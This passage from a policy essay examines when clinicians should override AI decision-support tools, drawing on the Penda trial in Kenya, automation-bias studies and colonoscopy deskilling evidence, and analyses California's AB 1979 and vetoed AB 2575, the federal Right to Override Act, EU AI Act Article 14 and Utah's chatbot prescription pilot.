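A little algebra shows why this is likely to become more common as models improve. Suppose a model's recommendations are right a fraction *a* of the time. The clinician overturns a fraction *c* of the correct ones and fixes a fraction *w* of the wrong ones. The final decision is then right with probability

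a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

A clinician who reviews a model's recommendations will be right more often than the model alone only if w/c is greater than a/(1 − a), where *a* is the share of recommendations that are correct, *w* is the probability that the clinician fixes a wrong one, and *c* is the probability that the clinician overturns a correct one. When the model is right 80% of the time, the clinician has to be more than 4 times as likely to fix a wrong recommendation as to overturn a correct one. This threshold rises to 9 times at 90% and 49 times at 98%.

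If a clinician corrects half of a model's wrong recommendations and overturns one in ten of its correct ones, her overrides raise accuracy from 80% to 82% with the weaker model but lower it from 90% to 86% with the stronger one. Her patients are still better off with the stronger model, but they would do better still if she accepted all of its recommendations.

The Kenyan trial offers some evidence on this from real clinics. A panel of six family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs behind red alerts. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in 284 cases, so it considered at most 35% of the 805 partial or complete departures from the advice justified.

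These figures strongly suggest that officers turned down a good deal of sound advice. However, partly following advice is not quite the same as overriding it, and an unjustified choice may not have harmed the patient.

### When clinicians accept bad advice

Telling clinicians to defer more often would reduce that problem, but they would accept wrong recommendations even more often than they already do. According to *AI Consilium*, an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses of written cases less accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a suggested diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *Large language models improve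 physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both of the effects named in its title.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often AI advice corrected errors and how often it introduced them in the same group of medical experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, they moved across an important 25% threshold to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

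On that threshold, the experts here would have done slightly better if they had never changed their minds, whereas the reviewers in the AMIE experiment would have done slightly better on diagnosis if they had never edited. Neither always keeping one's own judgment nor always accepting the advice is a good general rule, and giving a clinician the final say helps only to the extent that she can tell good advice from bad.

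### What the test cases leave out

Those who defend leaving the final decision to clinicians can reply that most of these experiments remove the clinician's main advantage. The physician and the model both work from a written case, which already contains the facts its author thought relevant, and neither can examine the patient. In a clinic, someone has to notice those facts before they can be recorded.

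Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and when she listened she heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The model flagged the heart rate in the notes, but it could not have heard the murmur. This is a single success that Njeri chose to tell, but it shows why "the model alone" is an artificial comparison in a clinic where somebody still has to take the pulse and listen to the heart.

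This reply justifies some overrides much better than others. Njeri had a patient in front of her, but AMIE's reviewers had only a transcript that the system had also processed, and their edits to its diagnoses did more harm than good. A physician in that position could probably help the patient more by calling them than by editing the system's diagnoses.

The reply also does not fully account for the Kenyan figures, because those officers were treating real patients and the panel still thought most of their choices unjustified. However, the panel worked from records, so it may have missed reasons that an officer did not write down, such as a mother being unable to afford the test. The panel also saw the model's advice when it judged the officer's response, which may have biased its opinion towards the model's.

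### Whether experiments reflect ordinary use

Another objection is that experiments with planted errors exaggerate the danger of automation bias. The harm depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on how readily people believe it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those, pathologists adopted a wrong answer that would, in theory, have harmed the patient. Those 12 were 10% of the wrong answers but only 0.2% of all readings. If the researchers had made half the answers wrong and pathologists had adopted them at the same rate, 5% of readings would have been affected.

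An experiment with planted errors can show that people are susceptible to automation bias, but the loss of accuracy it measures is a poor guide to the loss on a ward where errors are rare. The bias could also be worse in practice, because volunteers in an experiment may suspect a trick and an officer at Penda may be seeing five or six patients an hour.

Records from Penda's clinics suggest that both things happen. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from 2024, before the colour-coded version was introduced. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so they did not follow the tool automatically. But the reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Officers may have already intended to do some of what those 67 recommended,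 so the tool did not necessarily cause them all. In 118 visits, the tool's advice led officers to remove a risk from their first draft.

Penda's own audit of the same early tool had covered 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe output. If 7.8% of visits contained a harmful recommendation, as in the later review, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 3 in 10,000. Probably the two groups of reviewers judged harm differently, or the tool's performance changed between the reviews. Either way, a hospital that relies on its clinicians to catch bad advice should be cautious about its own estimate of how often the tool gives it.

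Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) interpret the mixed results as a reason to study how clinicians use these models, which researchers still know little about. A doctor who asks a model a question when she is stuck uses it very differently from an officer whose every note the model checks.

### Advice that works without being followed

Counting accepted and rejected recommendations can also understate the benefit. An officer may read an alert, take the child's temperature again, find it normal and keep her plan. The record shows a rejection, even though the alert prompted a useful check.

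The first study at Penda shows signs of this kind of influence. Over the study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first reply on at least one topic was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Officers who could see the alerts were apparently correcting their own mistakes before the software flagged them. Agweyu and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that officers who rely on the tool for years could lose skill.

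The second look is a good reason to show clinicians advice that they are free to refuse, but a less convincing reason to think their refusals are correct, since an officer can look twice and still be wrong. There is more reason to trust a refusal when the advice prompts the officer to check a fact instead of giving her a verdict. Njeri's alert prompted her to check the heart, and listening to it gave her better grounds for a decision than either she or the model had before. Penda could build on this by letting an officer dismiss certain red alerts only after she has repeated the relevant measurement or examination. This would take a minute or two and leave the treatment decision to her.

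## The legal right to override in California and elsewhere

Penda's managers could choose what an officer must do before she dismisses an alert. From January 2027, state law will limit that choice for hospitals and clinics in California. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires them to preserve clinicians' professional judgement when software informs care. The same day he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from punishment for using that judgement against the software. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) points out that professional judgement stays with the clinician, but the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law.

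### What AB 1979 requires

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed providers can still exercise independent judgement whenever clinical decision support informs a patient's care. The requirement covers providers acting within their scope of practice, meaning the tasks their licence allows them to perform.

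The law also bars hospitals from letting AI perform, on its own, a clinical function reserved by law for licensed professionals. They may not use AI to direct or guide unlicensed staff in performing one either. Trainees may use such tools under supervision while they work towards a licence.

The definition of clinical decision support covers AI systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it includes a sepsis alert. It excludes appointment management, such as booking and rescheduling, unless the software also does something that requires a licence. A product like Smart Triage would test that exclusion because it both books the appointment and decides how urgent the problem is. Nurses' shift schedules appear to fall outside the law. Some simple alarms may too, because California defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output,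 and a monitor that beeps at a fixed heart rate infers little, if anything.

KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) described the bill as requiring a doctor or nurse to have the final say, but the text only requires a hospital to take reasonable steps to preserve the ability to override. The law does not define which steps are reasonable. It also refers to "a" licensed provider, which leaves unclear whether every provider must have that ability. A hospital that lets only physicians stop a sepsis protocol could argue that the physician has kept her judgement and that stopping the protocol is outside a nurse's scope. A nurse could answer that the law protects every licensed provider in her own care of the patient. The correct reading will remain uncertain until a board or court has to decide.

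Legislators had considered stronger wording. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that they deleted a rule against basing any clinical decision solely on the software's output. The July version still allowed the state to use its ordinary penalties against hospitals and clinics that broke the law, but the final version omits these penalties. It gives the state's medical boards jurisdiction over physicians who violate the law, and it lets licensing boards seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Regulators keep any other powers they already have. But the main duty falls on hospitals, and the enforcement clause names only physicians as violators.

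AB 1979's author, Mia Bonta, supported the bill by citing an experiment, apparently the one by Jabbour and colleagues, in which advice from a systematically biased model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. Those clinicians were free to reject the advice, so a hospital could comply with the bill's main duty and still see the same drop in accuracy. A companion law, SB 503, deals with biased software more directly. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), it requires developers and hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify systems that could give some groups worse care, and to reduce that risk. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

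### What AB 2575 would have added

AB 2575 had an employment part and a liability part. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) has the version that reached the governor.

Under the employment part, an employer could not retaliate against a worker in direct patient care solely because she overrode the software's output or relied on it. The bill deliberately covered both. Its author, Liz Ortega, said in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that health workers were in a "double bind" because they took the blame if they followed a wrong output and risked retaliation if they overrode it. A worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The commissioner could investigate, order temporary relief, fine the employer or sue.

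The worker would still have had to meet the standard of care (the care a reasonably competent professional would give) and follow her employer's written policies. The second duty could have cancelled the protection, since a hospital might write a policy telling nurses to obey the alert. The drafters therefore excluded any policy that required a worker to accept the output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it.

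The liability part of AB 2575 would have stopped developers and hospitals from using a defence called superseding cause. If software recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse gives it, the software company may argue that her failure to catch the mistake was a new event that replaced its own fault as the legal cause of the injury, so it owes the patient nothing. Developers and hospitals could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame, that the software did not cause the injury, or that they had given clear warnings.

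California law already bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. After the veto, they can still try to blame the person who failed to stop the AI.

The June draft of Ortega's bill, California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026), also gave staff a right to information. It required hospitals to provide, on request, a list of the decision-support systems in use and a summary of each one's purpose, known limits, training data and validation. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. For some overrides, it would have helped staff more than the ban on retaliation. A nurse like Melissa Beebe, who suspected that the sepsis software had misread her leukaemia patient, could have checked whether anyone had tested it on such patients.

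### The case for the bill and the case against it

The California Nurses Association sponsored both bills. Its president, Sandy Reding, argues in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach the patient, and that employers want machines "to overrule us". Carmen Comsti, who handles the union's government relations, told Capitol Weekly that a nurse has a professional duty to speak up when she thinks something will not benefit her patient. An employer who punishes a nurse for an override therefore punishes her for doing part of her job. Neither Reding nor Comsti said how many nurses had been punished this way.

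A coalition representing hospitals, physicians, health plans and life-science companies urged senators to reject the bill. Its letter, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), made three main objections:

- Health workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override software without review, and patients could suffer.
- A hospital that dealt with a clinician's mistake through discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine a case, would risk liability for doing so.
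- The costs of compliance would weigh most on hospitals that serve poor patients.

The objection about peer review has some merit. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, reviewers thought most of the officers' departures from the software's advice were unjustified, and a hospital needs some way to correct a nurse who keeps dismissing true alarms. But "unrestrained" was an exaggeration, because even the June draft kept the duty to meet the standard of care. The letter, dated 18 August, also predates three further rounds of amendments, and much of it concerns disclosure duties that the final bill did not contain.

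The California Hospital Association's later summary, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, describes the bill as forbidding adverse action after an override "even when a patient is harmed". It omits the exception that mattered most to hospitals, which would have let them discipline a nurse for examining the patient carelessly.

The state Labor Commissioner's office expected to spend $3 million to $7 million a year on the bill, and the public health department $1.8 million to $3.6 million. Those estimates date from July, when the bill still included the disclosure duties, so the final version would probably have cost less.

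### Newsom's reasons for the veto

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom's reasons were that he considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care.

The "solely" test would probably have been harder on nurses than on hospitals. An employer who wants to punish a nurse can usually find a second reason, such as late charting or a rude remark to the charge nurse, and the nurse would then have had to show that this reason was a pretext. Nurses would have been better protected if they had only needed to show that the override was one of the reasons. But hospitals would then have faced more complaints about discipline they had good grounds for, which is presumably why legislators chose the narrower test.

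The bill partly answered the point about expertise, since it did not require the commissioner to decide whether the nurse had met the standard of care. But that question would have been hard to avoid in practice. If a hospital says it suspended a nurse for poor care, the obvious way to test the claim is to examine the quality of her care. The commissioner could consider other evidence, such as whether the hospital had suspended nurses who made similar mistakes but had not overridden any software. A revised bill could also let the commissioner consult a panel of clinicians. Newsom's objection is a reason to change the procedure, but it doesn't show that nurses need no protection.

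Holland & Knight also report that Newsom praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to them. He leaves office in January, as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* notes, so his successor will decide on any new version.

### One declined alert under both bills

Suppose that in 2027 a hospital's software flags a patient for sepsis. The bedside nurse examines him, thinks the alert is wrong and does not start the protocol. Her manager suspends her for three shifts. The next day the patient goes into septic shock and suffers lasting damage, and his family sues.

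| Question | Under AB 1979, now law | If AB 2575 had also become law |
|---|---|---|
| Could she decline the alert? | Perhaps, depending on her scope of practice and what counts as a reasonable step | Yes, within her scope of practice |
| Could the hospital suspend her? | The law contains no rule on discipline | Not solely for the override |
| Where could she complain? | To a licensing board, with no procedure written for her case | To the Labor Commissioner |
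| Could the family sue her for negligence? | Yes | Yes |

Under AB 1979, the best argument for a nurse suspended after declining a sepsis alert is that a hospital that suspends nurses for disagreeing with software has not preserved their ability to judge. The argument is reasonable, but it is unclear where she could bring it. The hospital can reply that she exercised her judgement when she declined the alert, and that it suspended her for not following its sepsis protocol.

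Under AB 2575, the hospital could not have relied on a sepsis protocol that required nurses to begin treatment whenever the software flagged a patient, because such a rule amounts to an order to accept the output. But if the protocol required nurses to take a full set of vital signs and phone a physician within 15 minutes, and the nurse had done neither, the hospital could have suspended her for that. The bill would thus have pushed hospitals towards protocols that require a prompt examination and a phone call but leave the treatment decision open, much like the workflow at Duke.

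The harm to the patient complicates her position but does not settle it. She decided before anyone knew the outcome, and a careful examination can still lead to a wrong conclusion. But an employer who learns that the patient went into shock will find it easier to call her examination careless. In this example, the manager suspended her before the patient got worse, and that timing would have been useful evidence that the override itself was the reason for the suspension.

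Another law that Newsom signed the same day, SB 947, might help a nurse who overrides an alert a little. From July 2027, it will prevent employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based on software output alone. A person must support the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) places the law among several union-backed measures. However, SB 947 concerns software that assesses employees, and a sepsis score assesses a patient. The law would probably cover a dashboard that ranked nurses by how often they declined alerts, but it may not cover a manager who looked at one alert and decided for himself that the nurse was wrong.

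### When the nurse follows the alert

The liability part of AB 2575 would not have affected that case, because it concerned a failure to override, and the nurse did override. It would have applied if she had given in, for example if the alert had been wrong and she had followed the protocol, giving a patient with failing kidneys fluids that ended up in his lungs.

Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 50% of the blame to the software company, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the nurse. In a simplified division of the damages, the company pays $500,000, the hospital $300,000 and the nurse $200,000. But if the company persuades the court that the nurse's failure to override the software was a superseding cause, the company pays nothing. Assuming the hospital and the nurse still split the damages 3 to 2, the hospital would then pay $600,000 and the nurse $400,000 for the same conduct.

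A hospital usually pays for its employees' negligence, so the nurse is more likely to lose her job or licence than her savings. Courts also tend to accept superseding cause only when the later event was hard to foresee, and it is easy to foresee that a busy nurse will accept advice from software built to advise her. AB 2575 might therefore have changed fewer verdicts than either its supporters or its opponents expected. It would still have affected settlements, because even a weak defence can be worth money when it is expensive to fight.

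The bill reflects the principle that the York researchers argued for when they warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing the blame for tools they do not control. A nurse does not choose the software, its training data or its alert threshold. If the nurse has no say over the threshold, the people who set it should answer for the consequences. Cherns's principle that people who answer for a result should control the means of producing it leads to the same conclusion.

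Developers can object that they never meet the patient. The clinician may know about failing kidneys that the software has no record of, and relieving her of all responsibility would give her less reason to look. AB 2575 would still have left the nurse open to a negligence suit and let a jury assign her a share of the blame. A more serious worry is that a developer that fears lawsuits over missed cases can lower the alert threshold, which would give the same nurses more false alarms. Making developers liable for false alarms as well would reduce that incentive, but nobody sues over a few lost minutes, which is often all the harm a false alarm does.

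### Screening for mental-health care at Kaiser

The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which supported AB 1979, represents therapists at Kaiser Permanente. It complains that patients first seeking mental-health care used to be screened by licensed therapists, but are now screened by unlicensed staff reading scripted questions or through online questionnaires. The union's members also have jobs at stake in this dispute. If its account is accurate, the new law seems to address the practice directly, since it bans the use of AI to guide unlicensed staff through work that requires a licence.

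The union would have to establish two things. The first is that the screening is a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Deciding whether a patient is suicidal surely qualifies and asking when she is free does not, but a short questionnaire about sleep and mood is somewhere in between. Kaiser could call the questionnaire part of booking an appointment, which the law exempts unless the task needs a licence.

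The ban also applies only if the tool includes AI. If people wrote a fixed list of questions and the computer just displays them, the ban may not apply, even if the arrangement works badly. A Californian provider that copied the scripted calls of England's NHS 111 might fall outside the ban because the software follows fixed rules.

AB 2575 would hardly have helped, because a right to override protects people who still take part in the decision, and the union's complaint is that Kaiser removed therapists from it. The therapist who used to do the screening has not rejected any output, because she now sees the patient only after the screening. The unlicensed operator has no professional judgement to protect and may see nothing to override.

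A third bill, SB 903, came closest to addressing the complaint, but Newsom vetoed it too. According to Holland & Knight, it would have required licensed professionals to review and approve triage by AI in psychotherapy. Nonalgorithmic explains that software could have scored a mental-health questionnaire, but interpreting the score would have required professional judgement. Newsom said the definitions were so broad that they would harm legitimate clinical tools. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that opponents had also argued clinicians would spend their time signing off on routine AI activity. That objection has some force, because hurried approvals are of little value.

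### The federal Right to Override Act

A federal bill, the *Right to Override Act*, goes further than either California bill. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

Under this bill, a health employer that uses clinical decision support would need a policy that lets professionals override it "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient. The employer would also have to train them on the software's limits and how to override it. The timing requirement matters for a nurse who has to find a physician before she can stop a protocol.

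The employment protection has no "solely" test. An employer could not take adverse action against a professional because she made a proper override. Adverse action includes dismissal, a more burdensome schedule, a bad performance review or a lost promotion. Fines could reach $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeated one. The bill has no standard-of-care exception like the one in AB 2575, but it protects only overrides that the professional judged appropriate and that were within her scope of practice.

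Each employer would also need a committee that included any union representing the staff and had at least as many non-managers as managers. It would meet every quarter to review how the policy was working and suggest improvements. The committee resembles Mumford's design groups, except that it would advise on policy and would not choose the software or redesign the work.

The bill forbids employers to share data on the overrides of a particular professional, or of a group small enough to identify its members. This would address the fear that managers will use such data against nurses, but it might also stop a hospital from doing what Penda did when it sent officers their own rates of unresolved alerts and coached them. Saleem and colleagues wanted hospitals to compare override rates by seniority, which could also become difficult on a small ward. An employer could still review how the software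 performed and share override data in a malpractice case. A better rule might let a clinical educator see individual overrides while keeping them from the people who decide on pay and discipline.

### Rules on design in Europe and at the FDA

The California and federal bills regulate how employers treat clinicians, while Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act regulates how companies build the software. A developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

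The EU rule, Article 14, sets stricter requirements than AB 1979 for what the overseer must know, but it does not protect a nurse whose employer punishes her for an override. It is also not yet in force for these systems. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include triage of emergency patients, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

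In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must, among other things, let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of having to rely primarily on them. A program that shows only a risk score would have difficulty meeting this condition. Failing to qualify does not make software illegal, but the FDA may then regulate it as a medical device.

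The test gives developers a reason to explain their recommendations, and Comsti's complaint to Capitol Weekly suggests that some nurses would welcome explanations. She said that nurses often do not know what goes into an AI tool or how it reaches its results, so they cannot double-check it. But an explanation does not give a nurse the power to act on it. At a hospital with a binding protocol, she could find an error in the reasons behind an alert and still need a physician's permission to stop following the protocol.

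| Measure | What the clinician gets | Protection from her employer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Ability to exercise judgement | None specified | In force from January 2027 |
| AB 2575 | Freedom to override or rely on output | No retaliation based solely on either | Vetoed |
| Right to Override Act | Timely override, training, a joint committee | No adverse action because of a proper override | Introduced in October 2025 |
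| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Software she can understand, reverse and stop | None in the article | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA test | A basis for the recommendation that she can review | None | In use |

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing an arrangement with no override, in which a chatbot renews prescriptions so that no clinician has to approve each one. The case for this is fairly strong for some medicines. A patient whose blood pressure tablets run out on a Friday may go without them until a doctor has time to repeat a decision she made a year ago. A renewal is also a narrower task than a diagnosis, because someone has already decided that the patient needs the drug.

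The risk is that the patient's kidneys have got worse in the meantime, for example, or that another doctor has prescribed a drug that interacts with the first. A physician might notice such a change while looking for something else, but a chatbot will find it only if the patient's answers or records show it. Clinicians can still have authority over such a system, but they have to use it in advance by deciding which drugs it may renew and which answers send a patient to a doctor. Staff at the Groves practice in England started using their authority in advance when they let software book appointments.

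A California clinic probably could not run the same pilot under AB 1979, because prescribing requires a licence and the software would be prescribing on its own. The states also differ on therapy. According to National Law Review, Utah permits mental-health chatbots that disclose that they are AI, while Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont allow only qualified professionals to provide psychotherapy.

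### Whether the right reaches the ward

In the Black Book survey of August 2026, 38% of 202 nurses felt safe overriding AI. Even if the sample was random, which it may not be in a market-research poll, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 31% to 45%. Even at the top of that range, most nurses did not feel safe. The survey cannot show whether they lacked a formal right to override or had one and did not trust it. A law can create the right, but nurses will trust it only after seeing a colleague use it without suffering for it.

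The new laws do little to limit the extra paperwork and data-based performance reviews that many of the same nurses reported. AB 1979 doesn't prohibit extra paperwork, and a five-minute form is probably not retaliation under AB 2575. The Right to Override Act would restrict reviews that use data about overrides. In California, SB 947 will require other evidence when software assessments lead to discipline, but a manager can make a nurse's job harder without formally disciplining her.

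A nurse who loses three shifts' pay also needs an answer soon. AB 2575 would have let her ask the Labor Commissioner for temporary relief during the investigation, whereas under AB 1979 she would first have to persuade a regulator that her case falls within its powers.

Union contracts can offer workers a shorter route to challenging discipline. They usually provide a grievance process, with a representative who knows the hospital and, if necessary, an arbitrator whose decision binds both sides. A contract can also cover details that a statute leaves open, such as who may stop a protocol at night, how long a nurse must wait for a physician, and whether an override can appear in her personnel file. Because the employer would have agreed to these terms, it could not easily claim that they were unclear.

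Some HCA nurses won AI protections in their 2024 contracts, but two years later Luke, the HCA nurse in Missouri, said that nobody at his facility could change a published schedule. His contract may not have included those protections, or they may not have covered scheduling. Either way, a contract helps only the nurses who have one, and someone has to be willing to file a grievance to enforce it. KALW reported that California Nurses Association members were picketing Kaiser hospitals over AI in the same week that AB 1979 was awaiting Newsom's decision, so even a large union with existing contracts did not think they were enough.

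Hospitals in California could make AB 1979 more effective than its enforcement clause alone would by defining "reasonable steps" for their own wards. They could tell nurses in writing which alerts they may decline, name a second physician to call when the first does not answer, and have clinical colleagues review disputed overrides before a manager considers discipline. Regulators could ask for the same measures. A hospital could then check whether these measures worked by asking its nurses the survey's question anonymously every year and counting how many nurses who had declined an alert were later disciplined for any reason.

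## Where the assumption of stable roles and organisations fails

When a California hospital tells its nurses in writing which alerts they may decline, it is planning for its current staff and software. By next year some of those nurses will have left, and the vendor may have replaced the model. The coal-mine researchers had less reason to worry about this because the composite teams they studied hardly changed.

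### The organisation as a container

Winter, Berente and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond the organizational 'container'*, argue that sociotechnical researchers kept treating each workplace as self-contained, like a colliery, after much work had changed. In *Information and Organization Best published paper 2014*, the journal's editor, Davidson (2015), lists the two assumptions they criticise as encapsulation and inheritance. Encapsulation means that the people, tasks and tools of a work system are all inside one organisation. Inheritance means that the system takes its goals, roles and equipment from that organisation.

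The assumptions of stable roles and stable organisations do not fit an agency nurse who answers alerts from Epic's sepsis model and follows steps that her hospital adopted partly because Medicare ties payment to them. Several organisations shape her work at once. Epic wants a product that suits hundreds of hospitals, Medicare wants comparable figures, and the agency wants nurses who can start work anywhere.

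Goals can also conflict inside one hospital. In *Why AI triage keeps failing in practice*, Ferguson and Ratto describe a project at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, where triage nurses help patients manage their symptoms. Executives wanted to treat more patients with limited money and to move the nurses out of busy clinics to a new site. The nurses wanted to protect the judgement and personal contact in their work, and were sceptical of yet another system.

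The designers watched the nurses for two months, then drew storyboards of possible futures. In one, AI took notes in the background. In another, it handled first contact with patients, while nurses supervised the difficult cases. The resulting design let nurses accept, change or ignore the AI's suggestions. Ferguson and Ratto report that arguments became shorter and more specific, but they took part in the project and give no figures on patients or workload.

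Joint optimisation requires someone who can change both the technology and the work. Suppose a vendor sets the alert threshold and a hospital sets the staffing. In the earlier example with 400 patients, a vendor that worries mainly about missed cases would choose the low threshold, and a hospital that can afford only one nurse would then catch the fewest deteriorating patients. Both choices are defensible, but the hospital can't reach the better combination without the vendor.

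Alter (2018), in *Applying Sociotechnical Thinking in the Competitive, Agile, Lean, Data-Driven World*, considers joint optimisation unsuitable wherever the social system is changing or hard to define. He also points out that commercial software packages now determine many of the choices organisations used to make about their own processes. He proposes starting from a problem and analysing the smallest set of people, tasks and tools in which it occurs. For a ward with too many false alarms, that might be the nurses, the alert and the phone. The narrow scope makes the analysis manageable, but if the vendor's model falls outside that scope, the ward still can't change it.

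Another version of the critique is that individuals now arrange their own work. In *Revising the Socio-technical Perspective for The 21st Century*, Fischer and Baskerville (2020) interviewed 18 professionals who used chat, video and file-sharing platforms. They found that these professionals formed small networks of close colleagues alongside the official structure, which weakened the organisation's influence over how they worked. A doctor who privately asks a language model for a second opinion is similarly working outside the official structure. But the interviewees had much more control over their tools than a ward nurse does, and Fischer acknowledges in a doctoral thesis (2018) that fixed company-wide systems still produce routines that change slowly.

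Hospitals also remain fairly stable containers in some respects. They hire and discipline staff, set rotas and decide which software to buy, and some, like Duke, build their own. The container critique therefore applies to them only to a degree, and it is useful to know which changes a hospital can't control.

### Staff who were not there when the rules were agreed

Rules about overrides depend on people remembering them. If a ward replaces a tenth of its staff each month, only about 28% of the people who agreed on the rules will still be there after a year. Trainees, such as the residents who carry the CHARTwatch phone at St. Michael's, may leave sooner because they rotate between wards.

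Kellogg (2021), in *Local Adaptation Without Work Intensification*, observed how staff changes affected a decision-support tool at an American primary care department she calls River. The tool reminded staff when patients were due for vaccinations and tests. Medical assistants, most of whom had a one-year diploma, checked the reminders the day before a visit and discussed them with the doctor. One assistant supported three regular doctors and eight trainees.

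River also used temporary assistants, who knew how to take a patient to a room and measure blood pressure but not how to use the tool. Permanent assistants therefore checked the reminders for the temps' doctors as well as their own, which one described as "double the workflow". Doctors also wanted assistants to remember where each doctor's preferences differed from the tool's recommendations, which one doctor considered "too high level for a temp".

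The tool gave everyone the same reminders, but only a few experienced people knew when to disregard them. If those people left, the department would lose that knowledge while continuing to use the reminders. Princess Margaret faced a related risk because it was training new nurses quickly while planning to separate triage nurses from the oncologists they worked with. The design team included shared spaces in the new site to protect the informal help that nurses gave each other.

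Written rules help, but they cannot replace working relationships. A new nurse may read that she can decline an alert and still not know whether the charge nurse will support her. A temporary replacement for one of Duke's rapid response nurses would have had the tablet but not her experience of making the calls. Agency nurses have even less to rely on, because a manager who dislikes an override can stop booking them. A rule against retaliation that covers only a hospital's own employees would not protect them.

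### Skills that may fade with use

A clinician can keep her formal authority but lose some of the skill she needs to use it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, whether a doctor used AI depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

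| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in examinations without AI was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who were used to the tool had become less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it.

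The comparison was not randomised, however, and other things changed between the two periods. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The last row of the table supports the suspicion that such changes affected the results, because even with AI the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Either their skills had faded too much for AI to make up for the loss, or something else had lowered detection in both groups.

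Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. She might much sooner lose the habit of searching the whole screen, and recover it quickly once she noticed. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool for a year and then test them all without it.

If the effect is real, it weakens the case for Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual work. The Polish doctors still did 47% of examinations without AI after it was introduced, but their detection rate in those examinations fell.

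The effect would also change the calculation behind joint optimisation, because today's choice of technology would alter what the staff can do tomorrow. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations before a hospital buys the tool. Afterwards they find them in 31% with it and 22% without it. If q is the share of examinations with AI, the hospital gains only when

31q + 22(1 − q) > 28

This requires q to exceed two-thirds. A hospital that used the tool in half of its examinations would find fewer adenomas than before, even though a trial comparing examinations with and without AI would make the tool look excellent.

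### Models and patients that change

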